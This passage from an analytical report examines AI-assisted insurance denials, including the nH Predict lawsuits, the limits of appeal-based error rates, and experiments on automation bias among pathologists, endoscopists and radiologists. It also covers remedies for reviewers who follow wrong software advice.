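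Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. These dates may slip, because in September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

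### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Critics usually turn to appeals because there is no direct measure of accuracy. Mello and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage plans in which nearly 82% of appeals against a refused prior authorisation succeeded, at least in part. In 2023, patients appealed only about 12% of 3.2 million denials, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, so successful appeals were about 10% of all denials. Nobody has rechecked the 88% that patients did not appeal, so the 82% rate cannot be applied to all refusals.

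The appeals put only very loose limits on the error rate. If every denial that nobody appealed was right, about 10% of all denials were wrong. If every one of them was wrong, the figure is 98%. The general formulas, where a is the share of denials that patients appeal and v the share of appeals that succeed, are

lowest = a × v

highest = 1 − a × (1 − v)

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
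|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2023 | 12% | 82% | 10% | 98% |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| UnitedHealth care after hospital, as the plaintiffs allege | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | Almost 100% |

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the last row. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* gives the figure as an error rate that the insurer knew about. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the plaintiffs took it from the share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed. If only two patients in a thousand appeal, the error rate among all denials could be almost anything.

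The true error rate is hard to estimate from appeals because patients decide whether to appeal, so the appealed cases aren't a random sample. Patients with a strong case, a large bill or a determined doctor are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the overturn rate higher than the error rate. Some patients with equally good cases are too ill or confused to appeal, which has the opposite effect. The first effect is probably stronger, but the appeal figures aren't enough to determine by how much.

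An overturned denial may also have been reasonable when the insurer made it. A doctor's office might leave out a record and supply it on appeal, and Cigna says its medical directors reverse denials when they receive such information. Other appeals fail when they should succeed. ProPublica reports that Cigna refused to cover a Maryland patient's $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

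The second row comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in nursing homes, summarises the data, which cover 19 insurers with 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, but the rate at individual insurers ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Patients probably don't differ enough between insurers to explain that range, so some insurers must be refusing people whom others would accept.

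The inspector general concluded from the high overturn rate only that "some enrollees" had initially been refused care they needed, according to AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. A companion report found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation overall, according to ASHE, a hospital engineering society, but the rate ranged from 14% at some insurers to 86% at others. An insurer with stricter appeals staff will have a lower overturn rate, even if its first decisions are worse.

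The report also singles out naviHealth. According to the hospital association AHA, naviHealth handled half of all the requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves and 9% at other contractors. The AHA also reports that insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials. HEALTH CARE un-covered links the 97% to the algorithm, but the figure covers requests for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such requests in May 2023. If that is true, the 97% is evidence about naviHealth's staff and rules, not the software.

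Insurers could measure the error rate directly. They could draw a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, and give the full files to doctors who don't know the first verdict. Four hundred files would be enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. Insurers could also add claims they know are payable to the batches for denial, as airports insert fake weapons into baggage scans, and count how many the medical directors approve. That would test the human review, which appeal figures can't do.

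### Laws that require a clinician to decide

One of the clearest rules is section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Judge Drozd found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim arguably can't oversee the software. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with the state's law, which calls for objectivity and flexibility in each case.

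These rules specify who must decide but set no minimum for how much that person must read. The court filings suggest that an insurer can argue it complied as long as a doctor approved each denial. State rules may also not cover every patient, as the Minnesota ruling on Medicare law suggests.

Mello and colleagues call this problem the "toothless human-in-the-loop". They worry about AI summaries as well as verdicts, because a doctor who reads a summary first may already have an answer in mind when they turn to the full file. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a clinician assesses the harder ones without an AI summary or a recommendation to deny. This would keep most of the time saving, because insurers approve most requests. The software's mistakes would then cost the insurer money, whereas a wrong denial can leave a patient without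 care. The proposal's weakness is that insurers would be certifying their own conduct.

The federal rules for Medicare Advantage set some standards for AI in prior authorisation, but according to Mello and colleagues they don't require plans to have a process for meeting those standards. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation, but KFF, a health policy research organisation, notes that a new federal pilot is testing AI tools for it on a limited set of services. The pilot could produce better evidence than the lawsuits if officials recheck a random sample of its refusals. A fall in spending alone would not show whether the software had stopped unnecessary or necessary care.

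### Veterans' claims and compulsory overtime

The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays compensation for injuries and illnesses that stem from military service. An examiner reads the medical and service records, decides whether the condition is connected to service, and rates its severity as a percentage. The department has used software to gather evidence for some kinds of claims, and during backlogs it has required staff to work overtime. Its examiners can therefore be both tired and dependent on software.

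The insurance cases are a poor guide to the accuracy of veterans' claims examiners. A Cigna doctor reviewing a batch of PxDx claims had almost nothing to read, but a veteran's file can be long, so fatigue can matter more. If the software leaves a medical record out of the evidence it gathers, the examiner can easily miss it too, as a caseworker can when relying on a faulty asylum summary.

The English breast screening results don't carry over to compulsory overtime either, because those readers chose when to stop.

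A single accuracy rate for the whole department can't separate the effects of overtime and software. Overtime is most common when the backlog is worst, and software tends to get the simplest claims, so claims decided in overtime or with software would differ from the others even if neither affected the examiners. A better test would compare each examiner's decisions on the same type of claim in ordinary hours and in overtime, with and without the software. Auditors would have to recheck the files without knowing when the examiner decided them or whether she used the software.

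## Hurried and tired reviewers with AI help: pathology and colonoscopy

A veterans' claims examiner on compulsory overtime may be tired, hurried and dependent on software at the same time. Software could help her most in that state, when she is most likely to miss things, but it could also mislead her most, because she lacks the time and attention to check its advice. An experiment with pathologists and an analysis of colonoscopies come closest to testing which effect is stronger, although neither involved anyone working at night.

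### Ten seconds an image

Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of cells in the tissue sample are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would take too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

Rosbach and colleagues used this task in a 2026 experiment. Twenty-eight experts, 25 of them pathologists, each judged 20 images alone and again two weeks later with AI estimates. The estimates and their errors came from a working program, which could also mark the cells it had detected. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

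In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), the image and the software's output blurred after 7.5 seconds. Experts could still enter an answer after the countdown ended.

| Average error, in percentage points | Expert alone | Expert with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer | 13.55 | 11.74 | 1.81 |
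| Ten-second timer | 15.29 | 12.23 | 3.06 |

The software helped in both conditions and helped more under the timer, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Everyone worked unaided first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

### Seven per cent of what?

To count cases of automation bias, the researchers called an estimate of the tumour cell percentage right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, the 7% reported in the paper, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing wrong advice. In 29 others, right advice corrected an expert who had been wrong. Near the threshold, the software therefore did about as much harm as good, although it reduced the average error.

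The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the software was right and could not have misled anyone. The useful rate is the share of wrong advice that overturned a right judgement. The paper doesn't give the number of assessments with wrong advice, but it must be at least 56. All 28 experts saw the same software estimate for a given image, so each image with wrong advice produced 28 assessments, and at least two such images were needed to produce 38 overturned judgements.

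| Images with wrong advice (of 20) | Assessments with wrong advice | Share in which it overturned a right judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 68% |
| 4 | 112 | 34% |
| 6 | 168 | 23% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% |

The software was very accurate on about half the images, so ten is probably the maximum. Many of its errors must also have left its estimate on the right side of 25%, so the true rate is probably well above 14%. Excluding the experts who were already wrong on their own would raise it further. In an appendix, the researchers count 234 assessments in which the software was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate. Dividing 38 by 234 gives 16%, but this is only a rough substitute because an estimate can be worse than the expert's and still be on the right side of 25%. The team released its data, so anyone could do the exact count.

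The 7% rate that Rosbach and colleagues found depends on how often the software was wrong, as does any rate calculated this way. Software that errs in 3% of cases could not produce a 7% rate even if every user always followed its advice. It therefore means little that, as they point out, their rate falls within the 6% to 11% that a 2012 review found in other medical fields.

The count is also too high because experts often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart. Some of the 38 would have crossed the 25% line without any advice, and a third round without the software would have shown how many.

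### What the timer changed

Of the 38 overturned judgements, 19 came with the timer and 19 without it. The researchers describe the frequency as stable, but with so few cases, the data are also consistent with the timer nearly doubling or nearly halving the rate.

The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 percentage points with the timer and 19.4 without it. The researchers had too few cases for their usual tests and present these figures as descriptive. A simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference is suggestive at best. In an earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues also found that reliance on the wrong advice was higher under the timer (0.65 compared with 0.58).

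These reliance scores measure how far an expert moved from her own estimate towards the software's. An expert who first said 20%, saw a software estimate of 40% and then answered 30% moved halfway, which scores 0.5. Across nearly all the assessments, right and wrong, the average was 0.48 without the timer and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). This is the best evidence in the experiment that hurried people rely more on software.

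Relying more on the software isn't necessarily a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that it is sensible to move an estimate about halfway toward an independent second opinion, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. The software's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's in 297 assessments and further from it in 234. The experts' own estimates also got worse under the timer, so they had good reason to give the software more weight.

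Relying on the software does harm when experts can't tell good advice from bad, but these experts partly could. In a statistical model of their final answers, the software's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of that gap would have appeared anyway, because experts who look again after a poor first estimate tend to get closer to the truth, which looks the same as following good advice.

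Reliance was lower among experts with more years in the job. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the software.

### When the software repeats the expert's mistake

The 38 cases don't include errors in which the expert was wrong from the start and the software was wrong in the same direction. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* examines these errors. Its 28 participants match those of the 2026 paper in age, job and experience, so the group's three papers almost certainly analyse the same experiment and don't independently confirm each other.

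When the software's estimate shared the expert's error and was within 15 points of her own, it had a weight of 0.60 in her final answer, and her own first estimate had 0.25. When the two estimates were further apart, the software's had a weight of 0.43 and hers had 0.47. Rosbach and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They had expected time pressure to strengthen it, but it weakened, perhaps because hurried experts accept advice whether or not it agrees with them.

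The weights are unreliable because a model can barely distinguish which of two nearly equal numbers the expert used. The confidence result is easier to interpret. Experts rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 when the software made the same mistake as they did and 3.24 when it disagreed with them. It is normally reasonable to feel surer when a second opinion agrees, and the experts had no way to know that both were wrong. If a claims officer misreads a date and the software misreads it the same way, she will probably pass the file quickly and confidently. A test that counts only overturned judgements would miss this error.

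### Colonoscopies late in the session

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and then withdraws it slowly, looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Association Between Time*, combined two randomised trials from one hospital in Wuhan, China, with 1,780 patients in total. The trials covered software that marked possible polyps on the screen and software that monitored how fast the doctor withdrew the camera. The researchers called an examination late if it ended in the last two hours of the morning or afternoon session (11 a.m. to 1 p.m. or 3 to 5 p.m.).

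| | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.7% (49 of 357) | 5.7% (15 of 263) |
| Any AI | 23.0% (157 of 684) | 22.1% (105 of 476) |
| Polyp marker only | 25.3% (42 of 166) | 14.7% (15 of 102) |
| Speed monitor only | 19.5% (68 of 349) | 20.0% (55 of 275) |
| Both | 27.8% (47 of 169) | 35.4% (35 of 99) |

The counts match the percentages and add up to the two trials' totals. The summary at the top of the paper mistakenly says that unaided detection was higher late in the session, when it was lower.

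The paper's argument is that detection fell significantly without AI but not with it. That contrast alone doesn't prove that AI made the difference, but the published intervals imply that the two patterns differ (p of about 0.01). This calculation treats patients as independent even though at most ten doctors did all the examinations, so the true uncertainty is larger. The decline without AI also rests on very few patients. Doctors found adenomas in 15 of the late patients, compared with about 36 if the early rate had continued.

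The trials assigned patients at random to AI or no AI, but not to a time of day. Patients seen later in the day were less often there for routine screening (56%, compared with 64% of earlier patients). Lu and colleagues adjusted for this, but other differences may remain.

The polyp marker is the tool most like the flagging software in mammography and court review, and it did not clearly prevent the decline. With the marker alone, detection fell by about two-fifths late in the session. The group was small and the fall was not significant (p = 0.08), but the odds of finding an adenoma were about twice as high early in the session as late in it, close to the ratio without AI. With the speed monitor, detection held steady. A marker helps a doctor recognise what is already in view, but a tired doctor may have more need of a speed monitor, which makes her keep looking. This is a guess based on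 small groups that Lu and colleagues did not set out to compare.

The analysis can show that the software helped, but not whether doctors overlooked adenomas because the software hadn't marked them, since nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had. Most of the extra finds were also tiny, at five millimetres or less.

### A Danish trial without the decline

A newer trial did not find the same afternoon decline. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, followed 795 patients at four Danish centres that alternated between two weeks with AI software that marks polyps and two weeks without it. Unaided doctors and nurses found adenomas in 46.7% of patients before noon and 46.3% after. With AI, the rates rose to 57.7% and 61.9%.

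The two studies divided the day differently, but that doesn't explain their disagreement. Regrouping the unaided Wuhan patients at noon gives a detection rate of 13.7% before and 4.4% after, so the Danish way of dividing the day would also have shown the fall. The Danish trial could still have missed a decline of up to about ten points. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rate fell from 26.1% in the morning to 21.0% in the afternoon, well within that margin.

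Differences between the hospitals may matter more than the time of day. The Danish patients were about 15 years older on average, and many had come because of a positive screening test. Adenomas were therefore far more common among them, which matters because rare targets are easier to miss. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis of Neoplasms by Colonoscopy*, a small study of two doctors, notes that some reports found better detection in the afternoon. It suggests that the pattern depends on a doctor's daily rhythm and on whether she has worked all day or only the afternoon.

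Larger studies disagree about how much AI helps overall. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a polyp marker raised detection regardless of the doctor's skill in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. But *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) reports that experienced examiners had similar detection with and without AI in a randomised trial in German private practices. Neither report separates early from late examinations.

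### Hurry is different from tiredness

Working against a countdown or performing a late-morning colonoscopy is not the same as working a night shift. The timed part of the pathology experiment had ten images per round, which took only a few minutes, and the experts could have been fully rested. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that real pressure in a laboratory comes from the number of samples waiting, and that they did not examine sleep or stress.

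Hurry and tiredness can have opposite effects on how fast reviewers work. The pathologists had to answer faster, whereas radiologists tested after a night shift took longer over each X-ray and were still less accurate. A hurried reviewer may not have time to check the software's advice even when she knows she should, while a tired reviewer with enough time may not notice that anything needs checking.

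The Wuhan doctors could have been tired, rushing to finish before lunch, or both. Withdrawal was slightly shorter late in the session, averaging 7.8 minutes compared with 8.2 minutes early on. But among unaided examinations with a withdrawal of at least six minutes, detection still fell from 17.5% early in the session to 7.1% late, so haste alone doesn't seem to explain the decline. Lu and colleagues did not measure tiredness, however, and all the examinations took place between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., when the body clock favours being awake.

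A direct test would give night-shift reviewers stored cases with advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and matching cases without advice, at both the start and end of the shift. If wrong advice overturned 34% of right judgements at the start and 44% at the end, researchers would need about 370 cases at each time to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That count includes only cases in which a reviewer who would have been right saw wrong advice. The pathology experiment could detect only a much larger change.

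### Why studies disagree about automation bias

Researchers calculate rates of automation bias in such different ways that many of the results can't be compared.

| Study | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right judgements overturned by wrong advice, as a share of all assessments | 7% |
| The same experiment | The same errors, as a share of assessments with wrong advice | Probably 14% or more |
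| AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* | Wrong advice followed, when radiologists saw it first | 36% |
| Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* | Agreement with all advice, right or wrong | 59% |

In mammography, Taib and colleagues compared readers with and without the software and measured how much their sensitivity fell on the cancers it had missed. None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things, so the 7% for pathologists and the 36% for radiologists don't show that pathologists are five times as careful.

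The studies also differ in their participants and tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people working with AI on data. Some found strong automation bias and others little or none. Studies disagreed about whether experts are prone to it, even when the software worked similarly, making one recommendation that the user could accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche blame the conflicting results on poorly described tasks, experiments without a realistic setting, and participants who aren't the people the software is meant for. Only nine of the 24 non-chatbot tasks they list had participants from the intended group of users.

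They also observe that some overloaded people accept all of the software's results to save effort, while others stop using it. Nobody yet knows who will do which. These opposite reactions could also explain why studies of time pressure disagree. Rosbach and colleagues cite some in which hurried people depended more on automation and others in which they depended less.

The quality of the advice probably matters most, as the parole experiment in the table illustrates. Daish and colleagues asked 48 members of the American public to decide whether to grant parole to people described in short profiles. Some profiles came with a line of supposed AI advice, which was designed to be right exactly half the time. Participants were right in about 60% of cases with or without the advice. Their average confidence score also barely changed, at 16.6 without advice and 16.4 with it, whereas the pathologists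 became more confident when they had advice.

Participants agreed with the advice 58.9% of the time. Someone who ignored it would have agreed about half the time, so this is the rate to expect if participants followed it blindly in about 18% of cases and ignored it in the rest. Following random advice that often would lower accuracy by less than two points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. So the worthless advice influenced participants a little but didn't make them more confident. This is weak evidence about good software, which people can learn to trust, and about judges, who know much more about parole.

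### Remedies that researchers have tested

A radiology experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope gives reason to doubt the best-known remedy for following wrong AI advice, which is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the software's. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first, and abandoned a right answer for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after their own reading.

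The true benefit of judging first may be even smaller than these figures suggest. The 36.1% seems to include radiologists who saw the advice first but would have made the same mistake alone, while the 33.9% counts only people who had been right and changed their minds. Judging first still has the clear advantage of leaving a record of what the reviewer thought before the software influenced her, which an organisation can use to measure the problem. But it saves little time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task unaided, and a reviewer with four minutes for a 55-page file may rush the first judgement to get to the advice.

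Explanations had better results in the same experiment. When the software explained its advice, radiologists followed wrong advice less often whichever order they worked in, and the reductions were statistically significant at every level of experience. Evidence from other studies is mixed. The pathology software displayed examples of the cells it had classified, but pathologists still abandoned correct estimates after seeing its wrong ones. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the examples may have increased trust, but they did not test a version without examples. Ziadeh and Knoche report that model cards, which describe how developers trained a system and its known weaknesses, reduced automation bias in one study and had no effect in others.

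Daish and colleagues tried a chart showing participants how biased the AI might be against one ethnic group. Agreement with the AI fell only from 58.9% to 56.6%, which could be chance, and participants found the tool harder to use. The gap between participants' accuracy on men and on women shrank from 24 points unaided to 17 with advice and 11 with the chart, and the paper's main claim is that the chart therefore made decisions fairer. But participants judged 8 profiles unaided, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and such gaps shrink as the number of cases grows. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance. The results follow this pattern closely, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of questions would not matter.

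None of these experiments tested a remedy on people who were tired or short of time, which Rosbach and colleagues recommend doing. The test of the colonoscopy speed monitor came closest. Unlike the other remedies, the monitor only prompts the doctor to look properly and gives no verdict that she could wrongly accept. Software for claims or court files could do something similar, for instance by alerting a reviewer who is about to approve a file without opening the page on which the decision depends.
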